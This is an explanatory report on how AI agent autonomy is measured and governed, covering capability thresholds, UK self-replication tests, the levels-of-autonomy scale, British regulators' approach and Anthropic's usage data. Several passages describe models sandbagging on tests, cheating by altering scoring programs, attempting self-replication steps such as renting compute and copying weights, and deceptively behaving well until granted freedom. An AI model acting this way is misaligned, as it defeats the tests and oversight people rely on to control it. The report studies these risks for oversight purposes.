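| OpenAI | Top level: surviving and replicating with minimal instruction, or doing AI research alone (December 2023) | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research (April 2025) |
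| Google DeepMind | Renting hardware and sustaining copies of itself on it (May 2024) | Substantially speeding up AI development, or automating any of Google's AI research teams (2025) |

A likely reason for the change is that an AI that can speed up research could make every other danger arrive sooner, including self-replication. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of risks that it studies without a fixed threshold.

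Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security at its High threshold. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate ones. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also reviews a safety case before general release.

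Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to tighten security and make a written case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. These requirements were part of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories (tianpan.co, *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP*, 2025).

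### A threshold that may already be behind us

Anthropic's 2026 threshold depends on how AI affects the company's progress, which testing a single model cannot establish. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions. First, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

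Anthropic stated in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, which had unusual access to the company for its investigation, estimated that capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. It attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

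Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. That may well be true, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement for a threshold that is supposed to hold the company to account.

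A doubling of the pace of progress also implies much more AI involvement than it might seem. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so Cotra estimates that the methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speed-up in methods. Because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the present figure at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

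A more basic objection is that calling progress "twice" as fast requires a scale with equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. METR's estimate used an internal Anthropic index, and nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on such an index is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. With a differently spaced index, the same year of progress might have looked 1.5 or 3 times as fast. A threshold defined by a rate of progress therefore needs an index agreed in advance.

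### The UK's tests for self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still tests for abilities that could help a model escape human control. Its May 2025 research agenda includes autonomous systems among the risks it studies.

The institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the steps of self-replication separately, because letting a model attempt the whole process on the open internet would be unsafe. The steps are obtaining money and other resources, copying the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and keeping them running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Those models are long out of date, but evaluators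 can check newer ones for the abilities they lacked.

One success in ten attempts is an easier standard than METR's 50% point, but it suits a test for danger because an escaping model may only have to succeed once, whereas an employer needs an agent that works nearly every time. The hypothetical agent with a 4-hour horizon has a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. GPT-5's results suggest that attempts are often not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower than 93%, but still well above 23%.

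### Scaffolds and test-aware models

All of these tests measure a model together with its scaffold. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of tasks, then uses the one it chooses on the larger set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *METR Time Horizons* that METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for OpenAI's o1 models. A model that does badly with one set of tools may do well with another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings.

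A company might therefore test a model in March, find it safely below a threshold, and release it. By June, customers may have built a scaffold that pushes it above the threshold, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A safety margin helps, as does testing again when better scaffolds appear. Neither is much use if the company has already published the weights, because it can't recall them.

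A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It could then stay below a threshold that it should have crossed. If an agent cheats, for example by using the answer file or altering the scoring program, its score overstates its abilities.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose or cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR's human reviewers now check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

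This method works only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it trained the model. A tester with no help from the developer would have found it harder to rule out sandbagging.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, and often can't be scored automatically. METR lists these differences on its website and reports that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result.

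Kwa and colleagues measured part of the effect using repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A 4-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of work by someone who already knows the project.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises, could widen the gap. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that this training works best where a program can score the results, as in all of METR's original tasks. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in AI capabilities mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined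 tasks outside software, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

METR's November assessment, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

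In the same month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

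*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because the extrapolations come from a general index of capability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The ratios are good evidence against using a time horizon to predict how much of a job an agent could do.

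If tidy tasks make a model look more capable than it is, a company adds safeguards too early, which costs money and causes delays. The company adds them too late if a poor scaffold or sandbagging hides what the model can do. For a safety threshold, adding safeguards too late is worse, so the use of tidy tasks is a stronger objection to economic forecasts based on time horizons than to safety policies based on them.

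### The argument over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids scaffolds and human timing. Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

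In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025.

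Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures:

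| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. Companies could change the number by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. A limit could also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make progress.

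These arguments are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Several measures are harder to game than one, but the developers would also have to agree on what to do when the measures give conflicting results. The most cautious rule would be to act as soon as any measure reaches its limit.

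### Testing before anyone decides on supervision

The main argument for capability levels is that developers can test a model before anyone has decided how to supervise it. Oversight roles and permissions exist only once someone has built a product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and many companies may each make that decision for the same model.

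Developers have to make some decisions before they release a model. They have to protect its weights from the day training ends, and their own staff may start using it months before any customer does. Thieves who copy the weights can remove every approval step and choose their own scaffold. Security therefore has to depend on the worst that someone could do with the model, and only a capability test gives any indication of that.

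The case for using capability levels is much weaker for deciding what an agent may do once it is in use. Two companies might build agents on the same model, one to read invoices and the other to pay them. The model's capability level can't show whether someone should approve the payments.

The defence also depends on tests that give clear answers, and Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role policymakers expect of them. If a company had set a threshold at a 40-hour horizon, METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 wouldn't have shown whether the model had reached it, because the best estimate was 12 hours but the upper end of the interval was 66. A cautious company would act on the upper end and accept that it might be adding safeguards early. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because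 it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

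## Levels based on the user's role, and how UK regulators adapted them

Anyone who builds a product on an AI model must decide how much users will supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, grades agents by that decision. Its five levels take their names from the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In March 2026 four British regulators cited this scale in a paper on agents, but their own five levels are based on the agent instead of the user's role.

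### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show how the levels differ, they use the same example for each one. In it, an agent can click through programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. It shares a computer with its user, who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

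| Level and user's role | What the user controls | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The whole plan; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion | Suggests search terms, summarises reports the user is reading, completes lines of code |
| 2, collaborator | A plan that both can edit; the user can take over any of the agent's work | Drafts the plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data |
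| 3, consultant | Feedback and requests for changes; the user can pause the agent but may not be able to take over | Plans and does most of the research, asking which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable |
| 4, approver | Approval of important actions, including any the user lists beforehand | Chooses the sources and data, and asks only for passwords, access keys and a yes to the report's format |
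| 5, observer | An emergency off switch | Does everything and delivers a finished report with charts |

Neighbouring levels are easiest to tell apart when the agent runs into a problem. If the agent summarises an article badly, a collaborator can rewrite the summary, while a consultant may only be able to comment on it and wait for the agent to try again. If an analysis tool requires an access key, an approver's agent asks for one, while an observer's agent has to find a way around the problem.

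Approval alone doesn't identify a level, because both operators and approvers give it. An operator makes the plan and approves the agent's suggestions, whereas an approver sees only the decisions that the agent or the user's settings have marked as important. Level 4 therefore covers a wide range of approvers, from a user who wants to approve every login to one who wants to approve only payments and might see one request in a day's work.

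An observer can read the agent's activity logs and switch the agent off. This technically puts a human on the loop, but the observer can't correct one mistake without ending the whole job. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Possible exceptions are agents sealed off from the outside world and tasks so complex that a user's help would introduce errors.

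They also give reasons to prefer the lower levels. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and level 2 suits people who want to practise a skill, such as speaking a foreign language. Shneiderman's complaint that autonomy scales make full automation the goal therefore applies less to this scale than to most.

### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues argue that agents will not inevitably become more autonomous as models improve, even though better models can do more without help. Under their definition, autonomy depends on how developers design an agent, so developers can choose it separately from the agent's capability. In the research example, adding an approval step turns a level 5 agent into a level 4 one, while the model, the tools and the surroundings stay the same.

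A weak agent can also be highly autonomous. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might process figures in the background all day without supervision. Feng and colleagues would say it has high autonomy but low "agency", their term for the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The argument depends partly on how autonomy is defined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as a capacity, so by their definition an agent that can't finish the research alone isn't fully autonomous, however few approvals it needs. Feng and colleagues use the word for something else, which developers can control directly, but they don't show that the capacity definition is wrong.

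Developers can also lower an agent's autonomy more easily than they can usefully raise it. They can make any capable agent stop and ask for approval, but if an agent can't do the research well, removing the approval step only lets it write bad reports unsupervised.

Agents at the middle levels also need particular skills. A consultant's agent has to work out when to ask and what the user knows, and an approver's agent has to recognise risky actions that nobody listed beforehand. Feng and colleagues describe both as open questions, and accept that powerful capabilities help agents work well at every level. Capability therefore limits which levels are sensible, much as it limits the maximum permissions at ExxonMobil.

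Even a good design can't ensure that users perform the role it offers them. A user who approves everything without reading it is in effect an observer. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If an AI purchasing manager approves every order that a second agent proposes, the second agent is at level 4, where the user acts as an approver, even if no person ever sees an order. This definition is useful for engineers who build systems out of several agents, but it means that a low level doesn't guarantee the human involvement that laws on automated decisions require.

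Still, the argument is right that a company can't excuse an agent that makes payments unsupervised by pointing to how capable its model has become, because somebody at the company chose to leave out the approval step.

### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools, instructions and environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent. The issuer might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

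To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on a safety case, but it argues that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher, rather than that it is safe. The certifier would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

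One proposed use of certificates is to improve companies' safety thresholds. Some thresholds have depended on whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as earning its own money, without help. A level 5 agent might complete the task, while a level 4 version of it fails because it stops to wait for approval. If one click would let the level 4 version continue, the two are about equally dangerous, and the tester would know this from the certificate.

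Certificates could also help engineers combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help the agent needs to reach a pass mark. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it fails, a person or another AI gives it the kind of help an approver would, then the kind a consultant would, and so on until it passes. Suppose an agent gets these scores:

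| Help available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Approvals and rejections | 72% |
| Advice and feedback as well | 86% |

The agent is at level 3 with a pass mark of 80%, but it would be at level 4 with a pass mark of 70% and level 5 with 50%. Its design is the same each time, so a certificate would mean little without the pass mark and the list of tasks.

This test also measures capability, although the rest of the paper argues for separating capability from autonomy. The results could be dangerously misleading. Suppose one shopping agent always asks before it pays and does well once somebody approves, while another never asks but chooses so badly that it passes only when a person works alongside it. The test would put the first at level 4 and the second at level 2. A customer reading the certificates would think the second agent was more closely supervised, although it is the one that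 spends money without permission.

A certifier could avoid this mistake by testing separately whether the agent stops when it should. It could set tasks that include payments or deletions and count how often the agent goes ahead without asking. Better still, the developer could put the control outside the model, for example in a payment system that rejects any order the user hasn't confirmed. The certifier could then inspect that system instead of relying on the agent to behave the same way outside the test. Buyers could still use the assisted evaluation to judge how much help they should expect to give.

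Renewing certificates would be a practical problem. Many people will want to connect an agent to new services themselves, and each connection could invalidate a certificate that the developer obtained for a different set of tools. Feng and colleagues propose faster renewals for minor changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are minor. Linking an agent to a bank account, for example, is not a minor change, even though it may take only a few seconds.

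Other businesses would also learn less from a certificate than from the "authority traffic light" that Hacker and Holweg propose. For example, a steel supplier might want to know whether an agent may commit its owner to an €80,000 order. A level 4 certificate would show that the owner approves some actions, but not whether this order is one of them.

### The British version

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on March 31, cites Feng and colleagues when it introduces "levels of autonomy and sophistication". But it describes what a service does, and leaves the user's role to be inferred. The last column of this table gives the closest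 match on the original scale:

| DRCF level | What the service does | Closest user role |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only what the user asks for at that moment | Operator |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes what to do next, but leaves the doing to the user | Operator |
| Operator | Completes a limited workflow, such as an expense claim, once the user authorises it | Approver or observer |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work itself, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Approver |
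| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Observer |

The two scales are easy to confuse because they share names. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the human at their lowest level, while the DRCF uses it for the machine at its middle level. "Collaborator" also refers to a person on one scale and a machine on the other. OpenAI has added to the confusion by selling an agent called Operator, which Feng and colleagues place at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. If a company's contract says that its agent works "at operator level", the buyer could reasonably expect either a machine that waits for instructions or one that finishes the job.

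Describing the machine's role instead of the person's also makes capability part of the scale again. According to the DRCF, moving from tool to autonomous actor requires more initiative, memory, tool use and coordination. These are mostly features of the software, and they don't always increase as supervision decreases. The calculator agent that runs unattended all day is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition. On the DRCF's scale it could be a tool, because it is simple, or an operator, because it completes a limited workflow without help.

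The research agent causes the opposite problem. At level 5, the highest level based on the user's role, it plans the work, writes the report and gives the user only an off switch. The DRCF would probably still call it an operator, the middle level on its scale, because one report is a limited workflow and the agent doesn't manage resources or improve itself.

The DRCF's version suits regulators, who mostly deal with services that companies sell, and a consumer can understand "assistant" without learning a theory of user roles. It also gives a quick picture of the market. In March the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and described the two highest levels as still mostly theoretical.

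The law firm Ashurst considers the classification important, but the DRCF attaches no duties to any level and says that its paper doesn't indicate any member's policy. The levels mix autonomy with sophistication, which does little harm while they only describe the market. It would matter much more if a regulator reused the levels in a rule, because a company could argue for a lower level by pointing to whichever feature its agent lacked.

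Most of the DRCF's analysis isn't based on the levels. Its experts imagined the future using four scenarios that combine high or low capability with high or low adoption. The paper also sets no common definition of agentic AI for the four regulators. For its own purposes, it describes AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". The word "increasingly" describes a trend, so it doesn't help decide whether a particular service qualifies.

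### Responsibility without levels

The DRCF is much firmer about responsibility, saying that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the duty of the organisation using it to comply with the law. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop is still responsible, whether or not an employee approved the refusal.

The regulators have repeated this message as agents have reached the public. On October 30, 2026, they issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the statement's point is that the law still applies to AI agents, especially those offered to consumers.

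A joint letter to ministers from the DRCF (2026) followed on November 16 and set out what the regulators expect of companies that launch such agents. Loosemore quotes the DRCF's complaint that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". The FCA then published its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

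This suggests an argument against having levels at all. If a company is fully responsible for its agent at every level, a regulator can hold it to account without knowing the level. The company has a reason to supervise the agent properly, and it knows its own business better than a regulator does. It also gains nothing by describing its agent as less autonomous, so Koopman's "Level 2 loophole" has no equivalent here.

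The DRCF's paper gives the example of a large retailer that uses an agent to recommend products, arrange deliveries, give discounts and handle refunds. If the agent offers store credit, financial rules may apply. If it decides by itself who gets the credit, data-protection law may require meaningful human involvement. If it searches other shops' websites, it might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, with duties to protect users from illegal content. Consumer law covers refunds and unfair contract terms. Most of these rules apply because of what the agent does, and none of them refers to a five-level scale.

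But the argument assumes that people can identify the responsible company. The DRCF acknowledges that this may get harder when several agents interact, because an error in one can spread to the others and become difficult to trace. It also describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split between the companies that supply the model, build the system and use it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. These gaps weaken the case for relying on responsibility alone, but they do little to support levels, because a scale of autonomy wouldn't close them.

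The assumption about incentives is more doubtful. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of £20 each, and one customer in 20 complains and gets the money back. The retailer repays £1,000 and keeps £19,000. The CMA can order compensation and impose fines, which would change the retailer's incentives, but it first has to notice the pattern, and customers who never complained may not know the agent made a mistake. Being held responsible afterwards therefore gives the retailer little reason to supervise the agent carefully when each loss is small and hard to see.

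Some duties also have to be settled before anything goes wrong. The DRCF says there should be clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval, even though it insists that responsibility never changes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) considers these thresholds especially urgent where an outcome could change someone's legal position, and adds that human involvement must be real in such cases.

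The two demands are compatible because approval thresholds apply to actions, while a level applies to an agent. The retailer could let its agent grant refunds of up to £50 without approval, require an employee to approve larger ones, and have a trained person decide any disputed application for credit. No single level describes that agent, and none is needed. The retailer is equally responsible for all three kinds of decision, but its staff know which ones to check.

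The DRCF doesn't say where the thresholds should be or who should set them, and China's policy leaves the same questions open for its three classes of decision. The DRCF does suggest some points at which an agent could ask for permission, such as when it needs payment details or access to a new source of data. Too many requests would cause "consent fatigue", in which users stop reading them and agree automatically.

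Choosing these points is harder when an agent bundles several steps together. In one of the DRCF's examples, a shopping agent collects personal data, compares products, accepts a seller's terms and pays, shares data with other companies, and sends confirmations, almost at once. Asking for approval at each step would tire the user, and asking at the end would be too late. The natural place to ask is just before the agent accepts the terms and pays, as long as the request also mentions the data it is about to share. The user may not be able to recover the money or the data afterwards.

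When responsibility is fixed, a regulator doesn't need levels to decide whom to blame, but it still needs some way to rank agents if it wants to inspect the riskiest first. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a November statement by two groups of European Commission advisers, who want stronger testing and oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Deciding which uses are "highly autonomous" requires at least a rough grading of autonomy.

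### Letting agents earn autonomy

A threshold can change over time. Wiggin, another law firm, reports that the DRCF's discussions with industry produced the idea of releasing agents' capabilities in stages, so that people can monitor them in real time. AI safety researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 went further in their research priorities. They want agents to be given more autonomy based on their record. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the priorities, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes.

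The principles for managing agents from the Singapore meeting show how this could work. Under "least privilege", an agent starts with only the access its task requires. Traceable identities and audit logs link each action to a particular agent, which gives the company a record to judge. As good results accumulate, the company can raise the thresholds for approval, and it can lower them after a failure. Utah's acne pilot follows much the same pattern with prescriptions.

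An agent's track record is better evidence than a claim about its design, because it includes the mistakes that the agent and its users make. But it covers only what the agent has been allowed to do. If a purchasing agent has placed 2,000 orders under £50 without a problem, the company has good reason to let it continue and perhaps to raise the limit to £100. That record is little evidence of whether the agent should sign a two-year contract. To find out, the company could have the agent propose contracts for a buyer to decide on, and record how often the buyer finds something seriously wrong.

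The company would also have to decide what to do with the record when it replaces the underlying model. The new model may be more capable on average and still make mistakes that the old one never did. Starting a new record would be expensive, but keeping the whole old one would credit the new model with work it hadn't done. A sensible compromise, similar to renewing a certificate but cheaper, would be to lower the thresholds for a trial period after each major change.

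Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. The Singapore group warned that some models can now detect when people are testing them. An agent seeking more freedom for harmful purposes would have good reason to behave well until it got that freedom, so a clean record is much stronger evidence against incompetence than against deception.

The Singapore group also concluded that no single organisation can ensure an agent's reliability and security, because developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects all control parts of it. This complicates the British approach, which holds a shop responsible for its agent's behaviour. The shop may not learn that the supplier has changed the model until the agent starts making different decisions. Before giving the agent more authority based on its record, the shop would need a contract requiring the supplier to announce such changes in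 advance.

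## Measuring the autonomy of agents in use

Before a company gives an agent more freedom because of its good record, it needs to know how much freedom the agent already has. A setting that requires approval for every payment does little to limit the agent if staff approve payments without reading them. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which, like METR's time horizons, measure what an agent could do rather than how much freedom it has in use. Researchers have also tried reading an agent's code to find out what it is allowed to do, and counting what agents and their users actually do.

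### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues tried the first approach on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework that supplies much of an agent's scaffold. They never ran the agents. Instead, three researchers searched the source code for the settings that control five attributes, and graded each attribute at one of three levels:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
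|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools that the developer set up | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that keeps the agent from directly altering the computer it runs on | Both the internet and the computer itself |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | A flexible sequence with a maximum length | No maximum |
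| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

The first two attributes determine how much impact the agent can have, and the other three how closely people can oversee it.

Suppose a shop has an agent that turns its sales files into a weekly chart. The agent writes and runs its own code, so it gets the higher grade for actions. The code runs inside a container, but the agent also has a web browser, so its environment gets a middle grade. It gets three more middle grades because it can send itself at most 12 replies before it has to stop, checks with the owner only about whether it has finished, and keeps a log. The method doesn't combine the five grades into one level, so it avoids the averaging problem that makes ALFUS scores hard to interpret.

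Suppose the shop has a second agent that can't run code but has a tool for paying suppliers. It gets only a middle grade for actions because the developer set up the tool in advance, even though this agent could do far more damage than the one that draws charts. The grades measure the range of actions an agent can take and reflect little of how serious each one would be.

The lowest grade for human involvement can also be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" consult its user normally waits for an answer, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has added an automatic reply. Both versions would get the same grade here, although the difference between them is roughly that between levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale.

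Eight of the ten applications got the higher grade for actions, and seven got it for human involvement. Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings. One exception, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container. Defaults therefore give a framework's designers a lot of influence over agents that other developers build, and a regulator might get more from talking to those designers than from inspecting hundreds of applications.

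### How far the raters agreed

A grade is only useful to a regulator if different inspectors would give the same one. Cihon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with what luck would produce:

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *E* is the share that would match by chance, given how often the raters use each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters used all three grades equally often, a third of pairs would match by chance, so a kappa of 0.64 would mean that about 76% of pairs matched.

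The overall kappa was 0.64, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement and 0.60 for environment, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions makes the raters' agreement look lower than it was, because most of the applications got the same grade. The final scores put eight applications in the higher grade and two in the middle. If the individual ratings were split in the same proportions, 68% of pairs would match by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that about 78% matched. The raters would then have been unanimous on six or seven of the ten applications.

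That is still a problem for a regulator, because the low kappa means the raters had trouble identifying the unusual cases. If the law put extra duties on agents that can run any code, the disputes would be about which agents are exempt, and the raters were least reliable on that question. A company seeking an autonomy certificate could look for an inspector who tends to give the lower grade.

The raters disagreed partly because the AutoGen settings don't show everything an agent can do, since developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. A regulator could address this by requiring a complete list of tools before grading starts. Disagreement about observability is harder to fix, because the raters had to judge whether a log that helps a developer find bugs also gives the user any information. The published results also conflict on this attribute, with no application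 in the lowest grade in the text and five in the table. All of these kappas are rough estimates because they are based on ten applications.

Code inspection is safe and takes few resources, and an AI could eventually do much of it. But code shows only what an agent is permitted to do, not what it does in use. For example, an agent permitted to run any program might only ever draw charts.

Merlin Stein, who co-led the AutoGen study, later studied the tools that developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public tools and estimated their use from download counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. Governments can collect this data without any company's permission, and it gives them a useful early warning. Stein points out that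 it doesn't measure autonomy, because an agent that asks before sending an email and one that doesn't can use the same tool. A download also doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool.

### What Anthropic's logs show

The largest study of agents in use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company's researchers analysed sessions of Claude Code, the coding agent it sells, and 998,481 actions that other companies' agents took through its API, the interface for building products on its models. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data and did not read it themselves.

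One measure of autonomy is the length of a Claude Code turn, which is how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and it later fell somewhat.

The growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic took this as a sign that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy doesn't simply follow from capability.

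Time is a crude measure of autonomy. By that measure, an agent that waits 40 minutes for a slow test to finish is more autonomous than one that deletes a database in ten seconds. A faster model would also rate as less autonomous than a slower one doing the same work.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

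Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the usual terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't show that they supervise as much as before. A later Anthropic study found that each instruction leads to about ten actions on average. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns means stepping in about once every 110 actions.

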